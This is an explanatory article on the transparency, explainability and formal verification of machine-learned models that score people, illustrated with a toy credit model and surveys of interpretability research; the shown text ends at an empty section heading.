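# Transparency and explainability of the parameters in machine-learned models that evaluate people

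## What are a model's parameters, and how do they turn a record into a score?

When deciding whether to refuse a loan, many lenders use a computer model to calculate a score from the applicant's record, then compare the score with a limit. The score also depends on numbers inside the model, called parameters, which were set by a machine-learning procedure using the records of earlier borrowers, rather than by anyone at the bank. If a refused applicant asks for the reason, the loan officer may know the record, the score and the limit and still be unable to explain why the record led to that score.

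An evaluation model outputs a score, rank or class for a person. Since automated scoring of consumer credit spread in the 1970s, people have argued about how much of such a model's workings should be open to view. Transparency usually means that the people who use a model, regulate it or receive its scores can find out what data it uses and how its makers built and tested it. A model is explainable if there is some way to get at least partial information about how it works or why it produced a given output. The textbook chapter *Explainability* draws roughly this distinction, but warns that researchers use the terms inconsistently and that many of the definitions contradict each other.

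Machine-learned parameters make a model hard to verify and its scores hard to explain. Verifying a model means showing that it has some property for every possible record, not only for the records somebody tested. A lender might want to verify, for instance, that an extra missed payment never improves anyone's score. Explaining a score means saying why a particular record produced it.

### Where evaluation models are in use

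The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among the financial firms, 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting (deciding whom to lend to and on what terms). Routine use is lower, since that figure includes pilots. Outside software development and fraud detection, most of the uses in the survey were still at the pilot or development stage.

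Of the thirteen banks that described their practice to the European Central Bank in 2025, ten used AI for credit scoring, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Staff normally made the decision with the model's output as support, but the banks decided some small retail loans automatically.

Employers use software to set targets for workers, reward or sanction their performance, and rank them on leaderboards. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 90% of the American managers said their firms had tools for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Not all of these tools contain AI. Of the managers whose firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, 27% said they could not follow the logic of its decisions. According to *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, in the trade publication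 CPA Practice Advisor, 35% of hiring managers asked how their companies use AI mentioned screening or ranking applications.

Public bodies use such models too. Benefit agencies score claims to decide which ones to investigate, and schools and universities score students to find those likely to drop out. American judges deciding on bail, sentencing or parole may see a risk score from a commercial system such as COMPAS. *Explainability* describes COMPAS as using a person's criminal history, demographic data and survey answers to predict how likely that person is to commit another crime, for example on a ten-point scale.

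### From a record to a score

An input is one item of a person's record that the model uses. A real credit model may have hundreds of inputs. The invented one below has two: *u*, the share of available credit in use, and *d*, the number of recent missed payments. Someone who owes 900 on a card with a limit of 1,000 has *u* = 0.9. The model combines the inputs into a score, *f*:

*f* = −3 + 2*u* + 0.5*d* + 1.5*ud*

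The parameters are the four numbers −3, 2, 0.5 and 1.5. They are the same for every applicant, and only *u* and *d* vary.

The score in this model is the log odds of default. If *p* is the probability that the borrower will default, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and *f* is the natural logarithm of the odds. To get back from the score to the probability, one calculates

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, negative scores to lower probabilities and positive scores to higher ones. The model uses log odds because a weighted sum of inputs can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression, and lenders relied on it long before the current interest in AI. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) note in *AI's impact on banking* that it is not yet clear whether logistic regression counts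 as AI under the European Union's AI Act.

A score becomes a decision by means of a cutoff. The lender in the example declines every application with *f* above −1, which corresponds to a default probability of about 27%. The refused applicant is using 90% of the available credit and has missed one payment, so *u* = 0.9 and *d* = 1:

*f* = −3 + 1.8 + 0.5 + 1.35 = 0.65

That is a default probability of about 66%, far over the cutoff, and the lender declines.

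The last term of the formula, 1.5*ud*, multiplies the two inputs together. It is an interaction term, and it makes the effect of *u* depend on *d*. For an applicant with no missed payments the term is zero, and a rise of 0.1 in *u* adds 0.2 to the score. With one missed payment the same rise adds 0.35, and with two it adds 0.5. Nobody can say how much a heavily used credit card counts against an applicant without first saying how many payments that applicant has missed. Four applicants show the effect:

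| Credit in use (*u*) | Missed payments (*d*) | Score (*f*) | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −2.6 | 7% | approve |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1.2 | 23% | approve |
| 0.2 | 1 | −1.8 | 14% | approve |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.65 | 66% | decline |

The lender approves the applicant with high card use and no missed payments, and the applicant with low card use and a missed payment. It declines only the applicant with both high card use and a missed payment.

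Two inputs have one possible interaction, while a hundred have 4,950 possible two-way interactions and 161,700 three-way ones. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide to AI in lending for non-specialists, mentions that developers can keep a model easier to understand by limiting it to, say, three-way interactions, whereas a model without that limit might have interactions that involve dozens or hundreds of inputs.

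### Numbers that nobody chose

Lenders also apply rules that people write. A credit committee might decide to decline anyone who has missed three payments in the past year. If an applicant asks why the limit is three and not four, a committee member can answer from knowledge, even if they explain it badly. The number may have come from a report on losses or a compromise between the sales and risk departments. The loan model uses 1.5 rather than 1.2 because 1.5, together with the other three values, fitted the outcomes of past borrowers more closely, not because anyone argued for that number.

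People at the lender still made many choices about the model. They picked the inputs, added an interaction term to the formula, selected the past borrowers the model would learn from and defined what counts as a default. They also chose the cutoff, and they can defend that choice or change it without altering any parameter.

Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. It needs the records of past borrowers together with what became of them. Let *y* = 1 for a borrower who defaulted and *y* = 0 for one who repaid. For each record the model, with whatever parameters it has at that moment, gives a probability *p*, and a loss function turns the mismatch between *p* and *y* into one number. For outcomes of the yes-or-no kind the usual choice is

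*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For a borrower who did default, this simplifies to −ln *p*. The loss is 0.05 if the model predicted a 95% probability of default and 3.0 if it predicted 5%, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all the records.

The common method is to get there in small steps. For each parameter one calculates a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed as they were. The slopes together make up the gradient. A gradient step then moves every parameter a little way against its own slope:

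*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*θ*

In this formula, *θ* is any one of the parameters, ∂*L*/∂*θ* is its slope, and *η* is the step size, which the engineers choose. For the loan model, the slope equals (*p* − *y*) times whatever the parameter multiplies in the formula for *f*, which is 1 for the constant and *u*, *d* and *ud* for the other three parameters, in that order.

One step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose all four parameters start at zero, so that *f* = 0 and *p* = 50% for everybody. The first record belongs to a borrower with *u* = 0.9 and *d* = 1 who went on to default. Then *p* − *y* = −0.5, and the four slopes are −0.5, −0.45, −0.5 and −0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters become 0.05, 0.045, 0.05 and 0.045. The same borrower's score rises to 0.181 and the probability of default to 54.5%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. If the borrower had repaid, the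 step would have lowered all four parameters instead.

In practice each step usually averages the slopes over a batch of records, and a great many steps follow. The parameters settle once the upward pushes from borrowers who defaulted and the downward pushes from those who repaid cancel out. In the example they settle at −3, 2, 0.5 and 1.5. (Reinforcement learning works differently, adjusting parameters to raise a reward instead of to match recorded outcomes.)

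Once a credit model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed until the bank retrains it. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment. Two people with identical records who apply a week apart therefore get the same score, unless the bank has replaced the model in between.

### Trees, networks and language models

Few of the models now in question are as small as the loan example.

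A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The first might check whether *u* is above 0.7, and the next, for people above that threshold, might check whether *d* is at least 1. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds a score. Training chooses the input and threshold for each test to separate defaulters from repayers as cleanly as possible. The parameters are the thresholds and the values at the leaves. A tree four levels deep has at most 15 tests and 16 leaves, so it has at most 31 of these numbers, plus the choice of an input at each test. A tree can represent interactions between inputs because a test on missed payments may apply only to people on the high-use branch.

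Boosted trees are a long sequence of small trees whose outputs add up to one score. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Five hundred trees of the size just described hold up to 15,500 numbers. According to Singh and colleagues, the 13 banks relied mainly on models based on decision trees for credit scoring and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. It then passes the result to the units of the next layer. The weights and constants are the parameters. Every connection has its own weight, so the number of parameters grows quickly as units are added. A small network with 100 inputs, two layers of 64 units and a single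 output has 10,689 parameters. Networks that process images or speech commonly have millions.

Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. The largest now have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). An employer can give such a model a job advertisement and a CV and ask for a score out of ten, even if no one has trained it on the careers of past employees. Banks have been slower to try this with loans. None of those in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, citing development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness.

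### Access, skill and readability

An applicant may be unable to find out why a model gave them their score for any of three reasons: they cannot access the parameters, they lack the skill to read them, or nobody can read them. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, distinguished these forms of opacity in a 2016 paper on machine learning. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she argued that each calls for a different remedy.

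A company or public body may deny outsiders access to a model to protect its intellectual property or to avoid scrutiny. For the loan model, secrecy is the only serious obstacle, and the bank could remove it by publishing one line of algebra. COMPAS is a harder case. Journalists, researchers and the developers of COMPAS have disagreed for years over whether its scores are fair to Black defendants, and *Explainability* attributes part of the difficulty to outsiders being unable to inspect the model. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) considers secrecy difficult to eliminate because companies and governments have a clear interest in it, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that eliminating it may not be desirable in some cases.

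Applicants also need the skill to understand the formula for *f*. Receiving it helps them little if they don't know what a logarithm is. *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests better teaching of computational thinking, and independent experts to advise people affected by automated decisions. An hour with such an expert would probably be enough to understand a model with four parameters.

No amount of instruction does the same for a trillion parameters. Burrell traced this last form of opacity to a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematics of machine learning and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025). A person reading one number a second would need a little over four hours to read the 500 boosted trees, and about 31,700 years to read a trillion parameters. Publishing that many parameters would not help much on its own. *Explainability* points out that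 even with full access to COMPAS, it is not obvious that anyone could easily interpret and audit a model with thousands or millions of parameters.

A person's lack of skill and a model's unreadability can be hard to separate. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), opacity can depend on the user as well as the system, and even an expert who fully understands how each weight works may be unable to follow a model because it has so many. The paper adds that a model's own builders may not be able to tell which parts of the finished program follow from their instructions and which came from the training data.

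*The Tyranny of Data?* names a simpler model that people can interpret as the main remedy for one they can't, though the simpler model may be less accurate. Most of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their existing systems reached decisions, but the supervisors did not assess this claim. Some banks could name the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the process that combined them, and the banks had no common understanding of what explaining a decision would involve.

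## Why do the learned parameters not show what the model has learned?

A bank that owns its credit model can inspect every parameter and follow the arithmetic from an applicant's record to the score. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, accepts that someone with the inputs and weights of a modest neural network could trace the response of each of its thousands of units and so predict the output. That person would still not know why the network had classified the case correctly, or how much each unit had contributed.

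*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses the term "prediction opacity" for not knowing what patterns a trained model relies on when it produces an output. It distinguishes this from "learning opacity", which is not understanding how training arrived at the model's parameters.

A model can be too complex to understand as a whole even when each parameter can be traced to the data, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a lender replaced its model with a table of past default rates for a million combinations of age, income, occupation and other attributes. Nobody could take in the whole table or describe its general patterns, but anyone with the records could check an entry by dividing the number of defaults in that group by the number of borrowers. Now suppose a network has only two parameters, and the lender trained it in small steps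 on shuffled records without saving their order. An analyst could see what the network does with any record, but could not tell which borrowers' records had led to a parameter's final value.

### Numbers that mean little on their own

Different parameters can compute exactly the same thing. Suppose a unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, with weights 2 and 1, and replaces a negative sum with zero, a function called ReLU. Its outgoing weight is 3, so it contributes 3 × max(0, 2*a* + *b*) to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one gives 1.5 × max(0, 4*a* + 2*b*), which is equal for all values of *a* and *b*. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, for example, 3 × 2.8 and 1.5 × 5.6 are both 8.4. Any positive factor works in place of 2, as long as any constant the unit adds is scaled along with the incoming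 weights.

Engineers can also reorder the units in a layer without changing the scores, as long as each unit keeps its connections. Sixty-four units can be arranged in about 10^89 different orders. Two lenders' networks might therefore give every applicant the same score even though no two corresponding parameters match. A network can still be read, since one could rescale all the units to a common standard and sort them, but a weight of 4 is not necessarily more important than a weight of 2.

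A harder problem is that a network can spread one concept over many parameters and use one parameter for many concepts. Suppose two units, which may take negative values, must represent three rare facts about applicants: a past bankruptcy, seasonal income and a recent arrival from abroad. The network can represent a bankruptcy as (1, 0), seasonal income as (−0.5, 0.87) and a recent arrival as (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph these are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To test for bankruptcy, the next layer multiplies the two values by 1 and 0, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is 1 for someone with only a bankruptcy and 0 for someone with only one of the other facts. Similar tests work for seasonal income and recent arrival, so two units are enough for three facts that seldom coincide. When two facts do coincide, they interfere. A bankrupt applicant with seasonal income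 produces the values (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for both facts return about 0.5 instead of 1.

Neither unit in this example stands for any one fact, so someone who studied the units separately would not find "seasonal income" in either. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the neurons of language models as typically polysemantic, meaning that each performs many seemingly unrelated functions, and gives superposition as part of the likely cause. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) reports some superposition even in networks designed to discourage it.

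Inputs that rise and fall together cause trouble even in a model with no hidden units. Suppose a linear model uses a customer's card use this month and card use last month, and the two figures were equal for every borrower in the training records. Training can then settle only the sum of the two weights. All three of these models fit the records equally well:

| Weight on this month | Weight on last month | Effect on score if card use was 0.9 in both months | Effect if it fell from 0.9 to 0.1 |
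|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −3 | 1.8 | −2.2 |

The weights in the last row depend on where training began, so they shouldn't be read as evidence that heavy card use last month makes a person a safer borrower. Because the two inputs are equal, the slopes for their weights are equal too, and both weights move by the same amount at every step. If they start 8 apart, they finish 8 apart. In real records the two figures would be close but not equal. One pair of weights would then fit the data slightly better than the others, but a slightly different sample of borrowers could favor another pair.

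Interactions raise a different difficulty. In the loan model, *f* = −3 + 2*u* + 0.5*d* + 1.5*ud*, the 2 is the weight of card use only for people with no missed payments. Suppose an engineer decides to count missed payments from one instead of zero, so that the new input is *d*′ = *d* − 1. The same model then becomes

*f* = −2.5 + 3.5*u* + 0.5*d*′ + 1.5*ud*′

and the parameter on card use has gone from 2 to 3.5 without a change in anybody's score. In a network with ReLU units the dependence on the rest of the record can be total. A unit whose sum is negative for one applicant passes on a zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect on that person's score, though they may settle the next person's.

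In a model with four parameters, an analyst can handle these last problems by dropping one of two near-identical inputs or by stating the number of missed payments at which a weight applies. Superposition in a large network has no comparably simple fix, because nobody knows in advance how many concepts the network represents or which combinations of units to examine.

### How training arrives at its numbers

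Engineers know the training procedure exactly because they wrote it, and they can record every step. Yet Stein and Raidl list many things that happen in training that researchers struggle to explain, such as networks that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. They argue that training is a complex dynamical system, like the weather or a population of animals. The weights change over time according to the update rule, and the training data act as the environment.

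Such systems can be very sensitive to their starting point. In one model from population biology, the size of each generation, *x*, is measured as a share of the maximum and determines the size of the next through the rule *x*(new) = 4*x*(1 − *x*). After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996.

The evidence for networks is less direct, because the experiments that Stein and Raidl cite compare the probability distributions from which engineers randomly draw the starting weights. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio found that the choice between two uniform distributions could change a network's error on new data by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015 He and colleagues trained a network that failed to settle with one distribution but learned successfully with another. Stein and Raidl admit that whether this amounts to sensitivity depends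 on what one counts as a small change. The experiments also don't test the effect of changing the particular values drawn, so they are weaker evidence than the population example, in which changing a single number by 0.01 is enough. They do support Stein and Raidl's more modest point that engineers often cannot foresee how a distribution will perform and have to find a good one by trial and error.

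The next property is feedback, meaning that every weight's movement depends on the current values of the others and then affects how they move next. At the loan model's first training step, the slope for the constant was −0.5. That step changed all four parameters and raised the same borrower's default probability to 54.5%, so at a second step on the same record the slope would be −0.455. Researchers have struggled to find a manageable formula for the paths of individual weights in realistic networks, so they run experiments and generalize from the results instead. Stein and Raidl mention some of the usual risks of this approach, including experiments biased toward the result the researchers wanted, poorly defined concepts, and overconfidence in statistical tests.

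The result of training also depends on the data and their order. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognize shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied ones. Its accuracy on new images depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang imperceptibly changed a single training image, and the resulting network gave different predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

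Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be impossible to reduce, because networks would not learn as they do without them. They add that research into reducing opacity might be a "pipe dream", unless it involves building models that are interpretable from the start.

### How much of this is beyond remedy?

The loan model shows that feedback alone doesn't make learning opaque. It has feedback, as the changing slope shows, but the average loss of a logistic regression forms a bowl with a single lowest point, provided that no input duplicates another and no combination of inputs separates defaulters from repayers perfectly. With sensible step sizes, training therefore reaches the same four parameters from every starting point. Learning becomes opaque when the loss has many low points, as it does in a network with hidden layers, and the path determines which of them training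 reaches.

The argument is also narrower than its conclusion. Stein and Raidl examine networks trained on labeled examples and only "suspect" that a similar analysis would hold for other methods. When the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI to score credit, they relied mainly on models based on decision trees. Software grows an ordinary tree by comparing possible thresholds across all the records at once. It uses no starting weights, and the order of the records usually has no effect. Boosted trees are more like the networks because each new tree depends on the errors of the earlier ones, but it is an open question whether the argument extends to them.

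They compare their concept with Anders Søgaard's narrower "training-opacity", which means that experts cannot say, on inspection, how a network's parameters came from its training data. Learning opacity in the wider sense also includes questions such as why training is slow, which may matter to an engineer. A refused applicant has more reason to care about Søgaard's question of how other people's records produced the numbers now applied to them.

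Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computing system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is understanding how its code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Each can exist without the others. Creel illustrates the need for run transparency with a criminal risk score that uses prior arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, one has to know how the data were produced to detect this, because the algorithm and code don't show it.

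She also notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. A bank can know the first completely and still lack functional transparency about the second, which is roughly what Stein and Raidl mean by prediction opacity. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies Creel's scheme to deep networks and finds that they also lack structural transparency, since it is unclear whether or how the weights carry out any high-level rules. Learning opacity is harder to place in Creel's scheme. The engineers have the learning algorithm, the code and the data, but structural transparency in her sense requires more than being able to read code. An engineer who can't explain why the training program produces its result doesn't have it.

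The most important gap in the argument for irreducible opacity is the step from learning to prediction. Stein and Raidl reasonably expect progress in explaining one to help explain the other, but people may be able to read a finished network without knowing how it came about. The card-use example shows the reverse, since the starting values fully explain why the weights are 5 and −3, but someone who knows this learns nothing about credit. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description, as scientists do with natural systems. Their argument makes it unlikely that anyone will give a short account of how each weight in a large network got its value, but it doesn't settle how much people can learn from the finished weights.

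### Reading the parameters directly

Researchers have tried to interpret learned parameters mainly in language models, not in models that score loans. The most literal approach is to examine one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of the text were excluded.

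In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters, 0.4% of the weights passed repeated tests on fresh text, compared with 1.5% in a smaller ordinary model trained on simple stories. In two sparse models, in which training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero, 9.6% and 15% of the remaining weights passed. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. Even a weight that passes is only partly understood, because the rule describes when the weight matters, not what it does.

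Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built the better of those sparse models as part of a wider attempt to make networks readable by design. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code while keeping as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. This left a circuit, a group of connected units sufficient for the task. At equal accuracy, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

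A circuit for closing nested lists provided a better test of understanding. Gao and colleagues worked out that it estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because they predicted the error before they had seen it.

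Gao and colleagues also needed about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three circuits they studied closely, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. They had difficulty keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

Researchers have applied circuit tracing to much larger models, but the method analyzes a substitute for many of the model's neurons. Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of those neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another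 as the model produced an answer.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

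The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the loss comes from the substitute model. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on a smaller model with 18 layers. The best substitute chose the same next word or word fragment as the original for 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For a single prompt, researchers can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. Simplifying a graph enough to read it removes about nine-tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behavior it explained. The method also takes as given how the model moves information between words, so it does not explain why the model attends to one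 word and not another.

Some of this work is now automated. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model for the slow task of grouping related features, and it identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. The substitute features may not always be necessary. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be about as compact as circuits made of learned features.

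Parameter decomposition keeps the original parameters and looks for a better way to divide them up. A small grid of weights shows the idea. Suppose two units feed two others through the weights 3 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. This grid is the sum of two simpler ones:

| Original weights | Part that responds to the sum of the inputs | Part that responds to their difference |
|---|---|---|
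| 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

Each of the four original weights belongs to both parts, so reading the weights one by one would miss the parts. If the two inputs are equal, the difference part contributes nothing, and one can delete it for that case.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters. They searched for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given piece of text. They also wanted to be able to delete the unneeded parts in any combination, because two parts that cancel each other out might look unnecessary if they were only ever deleted together. They found 9,972 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had a recognizable role, and in a proof of concept the researchers edited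 some by hand to change how the model predicted words about emotions.

How much of the model these parts account for depends on how it is measured. With all of them switched on, the reconstruction predicted text as well as the original had 82% of the way through its training. Deleting the supposedly unneeded parts lowered that figure to between 8% and 27%, depending on the kind of deletion. A small rise in loss can cause a large drop in this percentage, because a model improves quickly early in training and slowly later. Here the loss rose only from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02.

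Deletions did more damage when Bushnaq and colleagues had a program search for the most harmful combination. They measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, on a scale where zero means no change. The figure was 0.8 after 20 rounds of searching and 25 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but write that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at that level. The method has nevertheless advanced quickly. A year earlier, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had demonstrated a previous version only on toy models and slightly larger ones. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the model it has now been applied to.

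## Can a trained model be verified?

A lender can prove some properties of a model's scores without knowing what each parameter means. In the loan model, *f* = −3 + 2*u* + 0.5*d* + 1.5*ud*, one more missed payment adds 0.5 + 1.5*u* to the score. Card use, *u*, is never negative, so the score always rises by at least 0.5. Since a higher score means a higher risk of default, an extra missed payment always counts against the applicant. The proof holds for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the lender's records.

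Few models allow such a short proof, and lenders mostly rely on testing.

### What testing can establish

To test the rule about missed payments, an engineer can take an applicant's record, add one missed payment and see whether the risk score falls. Suppose the engineer does this for *n* randomly chosen applicants and the model passes every time. If the model breaks the rule for a share *p* of all applicants, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 passes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule for no more than about 0.1% of applicants, which could still be 1,000 people a year for a lender with a million annual applicants.

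The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. A bank that tests a model on its existing customers learns little about how it will perform on people who apply through a new app. The bound also fails if applicants discover an error and change their records to exploit it, because those applicants are no longer a random sample.

Statistical validation uses similar reasoning to estimate averages, such as how often a model is right or what share of each group it approves. Estimating one group's approval rate to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires up to about 9,600 randomly chosen members of that group. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes similar fairness checks that sample from a classifier and a model of the population and give guarantees that hold with high probability. Such a guarantee may be enough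 for a regulator checking a rate, but it doesn't rule out an absurd score for a particular person.

Testing a model on every possible record would verify its behavior, but there are usually too many records. Twenty inputs with ten values each give 10^20 records, and a computer that scored a million per second would need about 3.2 million years. Real inputs often have fewer values. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, counted over 435 trillion possible records for a well-known German credit dataset that also has 20 inputs. The same computer would need almost 14 years to score them.

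### A proof for a network with two units

Formal verification uses a mathematical argument to cover every possible record, instead of testing a list of them. The first step is to state the property exactly. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), a paper on credit scoring, defines monotonicity in the usual way: if *d* ≤ *d*′ and the other inputs stay the same, then *f* with *d* must be no greater than *f* with *d*′. If *d* is the number of missed payments and *f* is the risk score, the score must never fall as missed payments rise.

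Suppose a lender wants to verify this for a small ReLU network with two hidden units, for all *u* from 0 to 1 and all *d* from 0 to 12:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*u* + *d* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *u* + *d* − 3)

*f* = −3 + 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

The minus sign in front of *h*₂ looks worrying because *h*₂ grows with missed payments but lowers the risk score. To check whether it does any harm, we can split the network into cases according to which units are active. A unit is active if its sum is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. In each case, the max functions disappear and *f* becomes a linear formula.

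| Active units | Formula for *f* | Effect of one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | 0 |
| *h*₁ only | −5 + 4*u* + 2*d* | +2 |
| *h*₂ only | impossible | none |
| both | −2 + 3*u* + *d* | +1 |

The third case can't occur. *h*₂ is active only when *u* + *d* is more than 3, and *h*₁ is inactive only when 2*u* + *d* is at most 1. These conditions can't both hold, because 2*u* + *d* is never smaller than *u* + *d*. In the other three cases, *f* stays level or rises. It doesn't jump at the border between cases, because a unit's output starts from zero when the unit becomes active. The property therefore holds for every record in the range.

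If training had given *h*₂ a weight of −3 instead of −1, the formula with both units active would be 4 + *u* − *d*, and every further missed payment would lower the risk score by 1. For an applicant with *u* = 0.9, the scores for zero to six missed payments would be −1.4, 0.6, 2.6, 1.9, 0.9, −0.1 and −1.1. With the cutoff at −1, the lender would approve this person with no missed payments, decline them with one to five, and approve them again with six. If nobody in the test records had more than one missed payment, adding one to each record would not reveal the problem, because the score doesn't fall until the third. Checking the cases reveals it and supplies a counterexample, a record that breaks the rule.

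### Why larger networks are harder

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2^*n* cases. A network with two layers of 64 units, which is small by current standards, has up to 3.4 × 10^38 cases. Many of these will be impossible, as one of the four above was, but a verifier still has to show that they are impossible.

A cleverer method might avoid the cases, but there is a limit to how much it could help. One basic question is whether any input within given linear limits makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets a given linear condition, such as a score below −1. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, credit Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021) with showing that this question is NP-complete. Anyone given such an input can confirm it quickly by running the network, but unless P = NP, no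 algorithm can answer the question for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

Verifying that a model is monotonic means showing that no counterexample exists. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result already known from work on extracting rules from networks. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer is easy to confirm, here with a counterexample. Checking that a decision never changes when only a protected attribute changes is also co-NP-complete.

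The proof for monotonicity turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions to satisfy. From the puzzle, one can quickly build a ReLU network *g* that outputs 0 for every input if the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 for some input if it has one. The proof then adds an input *t* between 0 and 1 and defines the score as max(0, *g* − *t*). If the puzzle has no solution, the score is always 0, so raising *t* never lowers it. If it has a solution, raising *t* from 0 to 1 can lower the score from 1 to 0. A fast monotonicity check that worked for all networks would therefore quickly determine whether any given puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

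These results concern the networks of a given size that are hardest to verify. A particular credit model might be easy to verify, and most practical work is on finding methods that do well on the networks people use.

### Bounds instead of cases

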